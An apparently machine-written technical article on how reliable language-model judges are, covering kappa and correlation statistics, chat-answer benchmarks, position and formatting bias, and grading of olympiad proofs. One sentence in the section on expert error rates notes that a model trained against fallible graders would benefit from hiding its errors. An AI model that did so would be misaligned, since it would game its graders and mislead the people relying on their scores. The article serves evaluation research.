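# Language models as judges in technical domains: how reliable are evaluator scores and human-feedback labels?

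## Judges, labels and how their reliability is measured

A model judge is a language model that scores, grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to choose between systems and to check whether a change improved a system, and many published results about AI now depend on judges' scores. To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with labels, which are recorded verdicts from people such as mathematicians who graded proofs, physicians who read two answers to the same medical question, or users who clicked on the reply they preferred. People make mistakes too, so agreement with their labels is an imperfect measure of a judge's reliability.

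Many tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer, such as a multiple-choice selection or a final number, against a key. A program can't check a proof or a treatment plan this way, because a good one can take many forms. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem with ordinary chat answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They thought it extremely hard to write rules for grading answers to open questions, and the older automatic metrics, which score an answer by its overlap with a reference text, did not help. People can grade such answers, but human grading is slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues used strong language models instead and called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge".

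Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, list speed, scale and freedom from fatigue among the advantages of using models as judges. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, collected 1.5 million scores from model judges on the outputs of 63 systems, more than a panel of experts would produce. Calderon, Reichart and Dror also warn that models may struggle with tasks that demand specialist knowledge, which are the tasks where human graders cost the most.

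### Setting up a judge

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The number of pairs becomes a problem as systems are added, since ten systems make 45 pairs and sixty make 1,770. To avoid this, Gera and colleagues compared every system with one fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4.

Grading on a scale takes less compute than pairwise comparison because the judge reads one answer at a time. Zheng and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, while Gera and colleagues tried both a 0 to 100 scale and five verbal labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". Scoring answers separately can miss a small difference between two good ones, and Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

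A rubric breaks the grade into parts. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) gave the judge ten checkable claims per science question and had it return YES or NO for each, so the score is a count. The prompt can be very short. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) uses answers from the exams that English pupils sit at about sixteen. Its prompt contains the question, the mark scheme, the pupil's answer and one line of instruction, and the model returns a single whole number.

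The judge may also get a reference solution, a known correct answer to compare with the output. For mathematical proofs, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives the judge a correct proof and a marking scheme from 0 to 7, with instructions that other valid proofs exist and that the scheme is advisory. A reference helps a judge that could not have solved the problem alone, but a judge that follows it too closely will fail a correct proof that takes another route.

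Zheng and colleagues begin their pairwise judge prompt with "Please act as an impartial judge" and ask for the better of two answers, based on factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. They instruct the judge to ignore the answers' order and length, give a brief explanation, and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. In one example, the question was how much a man spends if he buys five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45. Answer A gave \$115 and answer B gave \$295. Both are wrong, because 100 + 90 + 90 = 280. GPT-4, as judge, calculated all three subtotals correctly but added them up to 295 and chose B as the accurate answer. It got 280 when the researchers gave it the question alone.

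So the judge could do the sum, but the answers it was shown misled it. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and this arithmetic is trivial for current ones. The failure still shows what can go wrong with harder material, where a judge can write out a check that looks careful but ends at the answer it was shown.

### What people's labels are for

Human labels have two uses, the first of which is training models. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which output people would prefer. The developers then train a system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a reward model, unlike a pairwise judge, scores each response separately, and the higher score counts as the preference.

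The second use of labels is to test judges. Researchers treat a set of labels as correct and count how often the judge matches them. Labels used this way are called reference labels, and their sources vary widely. In the GCSE study, two examiners marked each answer. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), each label was one vote from one user of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between replies from two anonymous models. Han and Kim point out that if that user preferred the worse reply, every competent judge will disagree with the label, and the judges will appear to share a fault. When a recorded label differs from the one a careful expert process would have reached, the error is called label noise.

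The two jobs can also affect each other. Part of Zheng and colleagues' case for using GPT-4 as a judge was that models like it had already been trained with human feedback. If the people who supply training labels overrate confident prose, a judge can learn the same bias, and a test against similar people will then count that bias as agreement.

### Agreement on two labels

The table gives two invented cases in which an expert and a judge each mark the same 200 answers as correct or incorrect. The expert marks half of the answers as correct in the balanced set and 80% in the lopsided set.

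| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 145 |
| Only the judge accepts | 15 | 15 |
| Only the expert accepts | 15 | 15 |
| Both reject | 85 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 37.5% |
| False negative rate | 15% | 9.4% |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match, here 170 out of 200 in both columns. Its weakness is that two raters who never looked at the answers would match fairly often too. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that:

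$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To compute $p_e$, we multiply the share of items to which the first rater gives label $k$ by the share to which the second rater gives it, and add up these products over all labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

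In the balanced set, both raters accept half of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. In the lopsided set, both accept 80%, so chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.53. A judge that accepted every answer in the lopsided set would have a kappa of 0 but still reach 80% raw agreement, only 5 points below the 85% in this example.

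The false positive rate is the share of wrong or inadequate outputs that the judge accepts, which is 15 of 100 in the balanced set and 15 of 40 in the lopsided one. The false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects. For most technical uses the two rates should be reported separately, because a single error rate can hide a strong tendency to accept or to reject. Zhu's judge erred on under 5% of its verdicts, but it accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

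Kappa depends on the mix of labels as well as on the judge's error rates. If a judge wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 15% of correct ones, its kappa is 0.70 when half of the answers are correct, 0.60 when 80% are correct, and 0.31 when 95% are correct. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this effect, known as the "kappa paradox", starts to show once one label covers more than about 60% of the items. The study also tests an alternative statistic, AC1, which uses a different model of chance and hardly changes with the mix. Kappas from data sets with different mixes of labels are therefore not directly comparable.

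Kappa can be well below raw agreement even when the labels are evenly split. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports a case with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 and links the gap to one dominant rating. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.51, which is about what two evenly split labels would produce. A dominant rating is needed to explain the gap only if the scale had more than two labels.

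Researchers often describe kappa values with words such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. The words come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who offered no evidence for the cut-offs, so they are best treated only as names for ranges of kappa.

Agreement rates also depend on how ties are handled. Two raters who choose at random agree a third of the time if a tie is a third possible verdict, and half of the time if ties are excluded. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties included and 85% without them.

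### Agreement on grades

Marks from 0 to 7 have an order, and ordinary kappa ignores it: a judge that gives 6 where the expert gave 7 does as badly as one that gives 0. Quadratic weighted kappa charges each disagreement by the square of its size. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) uses it as the main measure. On a scale with $L$ possible grades, a judge that gives grade $j$ where the expert gave grade $i$ incurs the cost

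$$c(i,j) = \left(\frac{i-j}{L-1}\right)^2$$

and the statistic sets the average cost over all items against the average to expect by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average cost observed}}{\text{average cost expected by chance}}$$

The chance average is the average penalty we would expect if the two raters' grades were paired at random. On the 0–7 scale, the penalty is 1/49 for a disagreement of one mark and 1 for a disagreement of seven.

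A small example shows how much weighting can change kappa. An expert gives thirty answers a 0, thirty a 1 and thirty a 2, and the judge matches the expert on sixty of the ninety. In the first version, every miss is by one mark: ten 0s and ten 2s become 1s, five 1s become 0s and five 1s become 2s. In the second, the judge gets all the 1s right but turns fifteen 0s into 2s and fifteen 2s into 0s. Ordinary kappa is 0.50 in both versions, but quadratic weighted kappa is 0.73 in the first and 0 in the second.

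Correlation is the other common statistic for grades. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's version does the same with ranks. Neither one measures agreement. If an expert gives three proofs 3, 5 and 7 and the judge gives them 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is 1.0 even though no grades match. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first filter and then computes kappa. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out that a judge can follow the experts' grades closely over the whole scale and still disagree with them about who passes.

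Reporting the signed bias, the average of the judge's grade minus the reference grade, is a simple way to detect a harsh judge. In the example, it is −2 marks. The mean absolute error ignores the sign and gives the typical size of a miss. However, *RefGrader* (2025), a study of graders for competition proofs, points out that this error can be low when a grader mostly gives the most common grade, which is zero on very hard problems.

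These statistics are usually compared with the human agreement level, which is the same statistic calculated between two people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) states the convention that a judge is reliable when it agrees with people about as well as they agree among themselves. The GCSE study compares the model with each examiner separately, averages the two results, and compares that average with the agreement between the examiners. Had it compared the model with the examiners' average mark, the model would have had a steadier target than the examiners, who were each compared with a single person's marks.

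Calderon and colleagues criticize the convention of measuring how closely a judge matches people, partly because there is no agreed threshold for a good enough score and partly because matching people can never show that a judge is better than they are. Their alternative needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. It estimates how often the judge does as well as or better than a randomly chosen annotator, for instance by being closer to the majority. This comparison is fairer, but it still treats the majority view as the truth, even though experts may agree because they share a mistake.

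### Repeatable is not the same as right

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the example of a judge that always picks the first answer. Its test–retest reliability is perfect because it returns the same verdicts on every run, but those verdicts don't depend on the quality of the answers. Swapping the two answers reverses every verdict, which is the maximum possible position bias. If the better answer comes first half of the time, the judge's raw agreement with the correct verdicts is 50% and its kappa is 0.

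The order of answers in the test data can hide a judge that always picks the first one. RewardBench is a public set of preferred and rejected answers. Its standard loading program for language-model judges puts every preferred answer first, so an always-first judge would score 100%. Kappa can't separate good judges from bad ones here, because when the reference label never varies, $p_o$ equals $p_e$ and kappa is 0 for every judge. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the answers to get meaningful scores.

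Subtler statistics have the same problem. Zhu computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how strongly verdicts on the different lines of a rubric are related, and got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from error-free verdicts. The values were nearly identical, so the coefficient mostly described the set of answers. Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself needs correct labels or a design that deliberately varies the judge's instructions.

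Having the same judge grade more answers reduces random error in the average score, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce bias, which shifts the scores in one direction.

Finally, agreement can be measured on single outputs or on whole systems. Item-level agreement, the kind described so far, is whether the judge's verdict on an answer matches that answer's label. System-level agreement is whether the judge's average scores put the systems in the right order. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs of systems that the judge and the reference order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so two pairs in the wrong order give (34 − 2) / 36 = 0.89. The two levels can differ widely. Han and Kim had a judge with an item-level kappa of only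 0.30 and a tau of 0.89. Gera and colleagues explain why neither level guarantees the other. The order depends on how a judge's mistakes are spread over the systems, so a judge that makes few mistakes can still misplace a system if most of those mistakes favour it.

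## Chat answers: twenty-one judges tested against human votes

The claim that model judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. Their test set, MT-Bench, has 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They could vote for either answer or for a tie, but were told to use ties sparingly. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. They received questions at random, so a maths question did not necessarily go to a mathematician. LMSYS (2023), the group behind MT-Bench, released about 3,300 of the votes, and researchers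 still use them to test judges.

GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. Agreement was the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person gave the same verdict. The 66% agreement with ties is based on 1,343 votes on first-turn answers. The well-known 85% figure, which excludes ties, is based on 859 of those votes (64%).

People agreed with each other slightly less often, 63% of the time with ties and 81% without. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 was a better judge than they were, because any judge that usually sides with the majority will exceed the human agreement level. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A matches two of the three votes.

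Disagreement among people also limits how often any judge can match their votes. If two people choose the same one of two answers 81% of the time, and every question splits people in the same proportion, that split must be about 89 to 11. A judge that always picks the more popular answer then matches 89% of votes. If people are instead unanimous on some questions and evenly divided on the rest, the same judge matches only 81%. GPT-4's 85% in 2023 was already within that range.

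The average also depends on which systems are compared. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement, excluding ties, rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Someone choosing between two strong systems should expect agreement closer to 70%.

### Three benchmarks and three protocols

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, along with the JudgeBench and RewardBench benchmarks.

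JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to difficult exam, reasoning, maths and programming questions, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The questions already had answer keys or automatic tests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Both answers in a pair therefore come from the same model and have a similar style, which leaves a judge few clues apart from correctness. RewardBench is larger, with 2,981 pairs in this study, but easier. *JudgeBench* reports accuracy of up to 97% on RewardBench's maths and code pairs by late 2024, and suggests that reward models may have trained on some of the data.

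The agreement protocol compared each judge's verdicts with the labels on all three benchmarks. For the consistency protocol, 17 of the judges repeated MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times, with settings that minimise randomness, and also judged each pair in both orders. The bias protocol tested all 21 judges for position and length effects on MT-Bench only.

The table shows seven of the judges in order of release. The raw agreement figures leave out ties.

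| Judge | Released | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 83.0% | 0.45 | 75.1% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
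| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Mar 2026 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 86.8% | 0.72 | 0.83 |

### How much of the gap comes from chance

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa is 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. They write that with three balanced labels, where chance agreement is about a third, raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

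Chance agreement alone doesn't explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 84.8% and its kappa of 0.49, because it would have to be 70% to do so. With chance agreement of a third, 0.85 gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.78, and 0.80 gives 0.70. Even with two balanced labels, where chance agreement is 50%, 0.85 gives 0.70.

In the appendix, raw agreement excludes ties, following Zheng and colleagues, while kappa appears to cover all three verdicts, so the two columns describe different sets of comparisons. If chance agreement is a third, Opus 4.6's kappa implies a raw agreement of 0.333 + 0.489 × 0.667 = 0.66 with ties included. Of the 36-point gap between its raw agreement and kappa, about 19 points then come from excluding ties and 17 from correcting for chance.

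That split is an estimate, because the three verdicts may not be equally common, but a separate experiment supports it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and counted ties in both raw agreement and kappa. The best set-up reached 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549, a gap of only 16 points.

JudgeBench is another check, since its labels never include ties. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with 81.7% of the labels, which should give a kappa of 0.634 if the labels are balanced, and the reported kappa is 0.633. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% agreement should give 0.93, but the reported kappa is 0.84, probably because the model called some pairs ties and the raw agreement figure excluded them.

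Norman and colleagues are still right that 85% makes judges look better than they are and that studies should report kappa. But with ties included, Opus 4.6's estimated agreement with human votes is 66%, the same as GPT-4's in 2023 and close to the 63% at which people agreed with each other. By the same calculation, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 between people. A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is therefore about the level of agreement between two people, and it can't show whether a judge is any better than that.

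### Progress on questions with a right answer

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 have almost the same kappa on MT-Bench, 0.451 and 0.457, but they score 0.31 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 does much better still on JudgeBench, picking the wrong answer in about one pair in 23, compared with one in three for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o has a handicap on JudgeBench because the pairs come from questions that it could not answer reliably. *JudgeBench* measured a similar handicap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on a set built from its own answers. The handicap is unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's low score here, because Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which had no part in writing the pairs, have even lower kappas of 0.28 and 0.27.

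A more serious worry is that JudgeBench has been public since October 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its questions. That could explain some of the improvement, but I doubt it explains most of it, because the questions were equally available for training GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 scores far lower.

The 2026 scores may also be too low, because Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in most models that offer it. In *JudgeBench*, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% on this benchmark at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one. Those percentages can't be compared with the table's, because *JudgeBench* showed each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as wrong.

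Judges have become better at telling a correct answer from an incorrect one, but the improvement hardly shows when they are tested against human preference votes on chat answers. The JudgeBench task is still easier than much technical grading, because the judge can assume that one of the two answers is right.

### Changes in rank

Norman and colleagues report in their abstract that a judge's rank changes by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but a table in their appendix gives 15. Both figures refer to Llama 3.3 70B, which ranks 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench by the published kappas, so 15 is correct. They also write that Claude Opus 4.6 is in the top three on all three benchmarks, but it ranks fourth on RewardBench by the same kappas, 0.001 behind third place.

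The ranks on MT-Bench are not very informative, because only 0.035 of kappa separates 5th place from 17th. With 2,391 comparisons, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.03, even if every comparison counts as independent. Llama's fifth place is therefore uncertain, but its low kappa on JudgeBench is a substantial result.

Unequal settings may explain some of the other changes in rank. MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench, and GPT-oss 120B rises from 12th to 6th. The configuration table doesn't list reasoning as suppressed for either model, so they may have had an advantage on the harder questions.

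### Position bias

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested position bias with pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, and Claude-v1 for only 24%. The bias was much weaker when the answers differed in quality. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs comparing an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from LLaMA-13B.

Norman and colleagues measure the effect of answer order in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. The average flip rate was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%.

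Two judges had high test–retest reliability but also a clear position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the study's highest reliability on MT-Bench (0.992) and a bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

Soumik found position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges and concluded that such bias is now negligible. But the test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. Zheng and colleagues' 2023 judges did this too, yet they were strongly biased on answers that were similar but not identical.

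Order effects are much larger on other material. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that three small judges gave order-dependent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science news articles without allowing ties. Swapping the order of the summaries flipped the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article could shift their preference from the first summary to the second. Allowing ties and asking for a judgement on each criterion reduced the order effects by 44% to 65%.

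A judge's position bias on one task does not reliably predict its bias on another. Norman and colleagues found that position bias averaged only 0.020 for three Anthropic judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5. But on a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of those pairs, and the one shown first both times in just one.

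### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by padding each of 23 answers with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They suggest that length has become much less of a practical concern. They rightly limit the finding to their own prompt and measure, because Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 on summaries, with the longer summary winning 74% of the decided pairs. When all summaries were held to the same length budget, the longer one won 57%.

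Neither correlation isolates bias, because a longer answer may be better, or may be long because it rambles. Soumik came closer to isolating it by testing judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long, and a fair judge should have declared a tie. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All four models are among the 21 judges with near-zero correlations, so a low correlation on ordinary chat answers does not show that a judge is unaffected by padding.

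In the same experiment, formatting had a larger effect than length. Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.76) and Claude Sonnet 4 (+0.68) both favoured answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

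## Mathematical proofs: expert graders and model graders

Whether a proof is valid is much less a matter of taste than which of two chat replies is better, so mathematicians' labels should be more reliable than chat users' votes. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains enough labels to check this. Six language models wrote 5,062 proofs for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level, and thirteen people graded the proofs over four weeks. All the graders had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect and explained why, but could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. They marked 43% of the proofs as correct.

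### How often the experts are wrong

Two people graded about one proof in ten, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Dekoninck and colleagues use this figure to estimate how often one grader is wrong. Suppose that each grader gets a share $p$ of the proofs wrong, and that one grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

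This rearranges to $2p^2 - 2p + 0.096 = 0$, which gives $p = (1-\sqrt{0.808})/2 = 0.051$. (The other solution, 0.949, describes graders who are nearly always wrong.) A single grader is therefore wrong about 5% of the time. The agreement figure has a margin of error of ±2.6 points, and that alone means the error rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.5%.

The bigger uncertainty is the assumption of independence. When the project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements, most turned out to be cases where one grader had overlooked an error in the proof. Some errors are harder to see than others, and a subtle one can escape both graders. They then agree that a flawed proof is correct, and the double grading counts this as a success. If $c$ is the share of proofs that both graders get wrong, the disagreements are the proofs that exactly one of them gets wrong:

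$$0.096 = 2(p - c), \qquad p = 0.048 + c$$

If the graders make mistakes independently, both are wrong on only 0.3% of the proofs ($c$), and each is wrong on 5.1% ($p$), as before. But if both miss the same flaw in 3% of the proofs, each is wrong on 7.8%, and they still agree on 90.4%. We can't tell these cases apart from the double grading, so 5% is close to the lowest error rate that fits the data.

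An overall error rate also doesn't distinguish between accepting flawed proofs and rejecting valid ones. Suppose the graders never reject a valid proof and their only mistakes are overlooked flaws. Each disagreement is then a flawed proof that only one grader accepted. Since the graders rejected 57% of the proofs, each of them must accept 0.096 / (2 × 0.57) = 8.4% of the flawed ones, even if their mistakes are independent. A model that learns to write proofs these graders accept would benefit from making its errors hard to notice.

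### GPT-5 against the same labels

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested 13 models as judges on 292 of the proofs, without showing them a reference solution. GPT-5 matched the human label on 89.3% of the proofs with a single verdict and on 90.8% by majority vote over five. GPT-4.1 matched it on 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is on par with people, because its 90.8% is close to the 90.4% at which people agreed with each other. Both figures measure agreement with fallible labels, so neither is an accuracy. If 5% of the labels are wrong and GPT-5's mistakes are independent of the graders', its true accuracy $a$ satisfies

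$$0.908 = 0.95a + 0.05(1-a), \qquad a = \frac{0.908 - 0.05}{0.90} = 0.953$$

GPT-5 would then be right about 95% of the time, the same as the estimate for a person.

The labelling process gives some reason to doubt that GPT-5's errors are independent of errors in the labels. One or two people labelled each test proof, so when a grader missed a flaw, the mistake usually stayed in the label. After the first several hundred proofs, the graders also saw a list of possible problems with each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers told o4-mini not to include a verdict, and the graders did not agree with its separate verdicts significantly more often once they saw the lists. But GPT-5 comes from the same company and may miss the same flaws as o4-mini. If GPT-5 and the label are both wrong on 2% of the proofs, GPT-5's error rate is 9.2% − 5% + 2 × 2% = 8.2%, and its accuracy is about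 92%.

The parity also applies mainly to high-school olympiad problems. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, GPT-5's agreement with the labels was 83.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 70.9%. Three of the four models compared were least accurate when grading their own proofs. OpenAI's o3, for example, was right about 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by the other three models. A model that misunderstands a step when writing a proof will probably misunderstand it again when grading.

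### Three results from IMO-Bench

A few months later, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presented IMO-Bench, a set of tests that Google DeepMind had used while preparing its Gemini models for the 2025 olympiad. The paper reports three measurements of model judges that look hard to reconcile. A judge of short answers agreed with people 98.9% of the time. A judge of full proofs gave 14 models average scores that correlated with experts' scores at 0.93 to 0.96. But when models had to assign individual proofs one of four grades, the best model chose the right grade only 54.0% of the time.

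Grading a short answer requires very little mathematics. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finds the final answer in a solution and compares it with the answer key, and its instructions tell it to ignore the reasoning. It has to recognise, for instance, that "all real numbers except −4" describes the same set as two intervals joined together. It agreed with people on 791 of 800 answers, rejecting eight correct answers and accepting one wrong one. (The paper describes 98.9% as the accuracy on correct answers, but its table gives 98.5% for those and 98.9% overall.)

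A correct answer can come with a bad proof. One IMO-Bench problem asks for all strictly increasing functions from the real numbers onto the real numbers that satisfy $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. o3 tried functions of the form $ax + b$, found $g(x) = 5x$, and called it the only solution without considering any other kind of function. The answer is right, but an olympiad grader would give the proof few marks or none. Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often this happens on problems with final answers. When they also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although both had found similar numbers of correct answers.

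The high correlations for full proofs come from averaging, because each model's score covers 30 problems. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 marks out of 7. The error in an average over 30 proofs then has a standard deviation of 2.5 / √30 = 0.46 marks, or 6.5% of the maximum score. The experts' averages for the 14 models on the harder problems have a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points, so the expected correlation is

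$$r = \frac{16.5}{\sqrt{16.5^2 + 6.5^2}} = 0.93$$

Luong and colleagues found the same value on those problems. The actual errors may have been larger or smaller, but the example shows that a judge can be off by two or three marks on a typical proof and still put most models in the right order.

The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Google DeepMind's olympiad system scored 65.7% on the harder problems, and the next best of the 14 models scored 37.6%. Without the olympiad system, the standard deviation of the experts' averages falls to 10.1 points, and the same imaginary judge would have a correlation of only 0.84. Over 170 internal Google DeepMind systems, the real judge's correlation with experts was 0.87. If many of those systems had similar scores, that may explain why the correlation was lower than for the 14 models.

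The 54.0% comes from a harder task, IMO-GradingBench. This third part of IMO-Bench has 1,000 proofs graded by human experts, split about equally among four grades: correct (7 marks), almost (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The judges saw only the problem and the proof, whereas the judge in the correlation test also had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Each proof was scored separately, so errors could not average out, and a judge that chose "almost" for a proof worth 7 got no partial credit. Random guessing would score 25%, so 54.0% is a kappa of about 0.39. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the judge in the correlation test, chose the right grade only 44.3% of the time and was 2.1 marks off on average.

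Luong and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes by their proof judge. In one case, the judge missed a false step in a solution that in effect relied on the rule that if A is at least B and A is at least C, then B is at least C. Another solution used an approach that the reference solution and marking scheme didn't cover. It left out a condition in one lemma (an intermediate result), but this was easy to repair, and the human grader gave it 6 out of 7. The judge treated the whole solution as wrong. The judge also tended to score too high, which a correlation can't reveal. Luong and colleagues suggest using it for average scores and having people check any grade that matters individually.

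### What a reference solution adds

IMO-Bench can't show how much reference solutions helped, because its two proof tests also differed in averaging and in the grades available. In the Open Proof Corpus, a reference solution made little difference. With one, GPT-5's agreement with the labels fell by 0.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.7. The largest gain was 4.7 points, for a small model whose agreement was 70.7% without one. Dekoninck and colleagues found none of the gains statistically significant.

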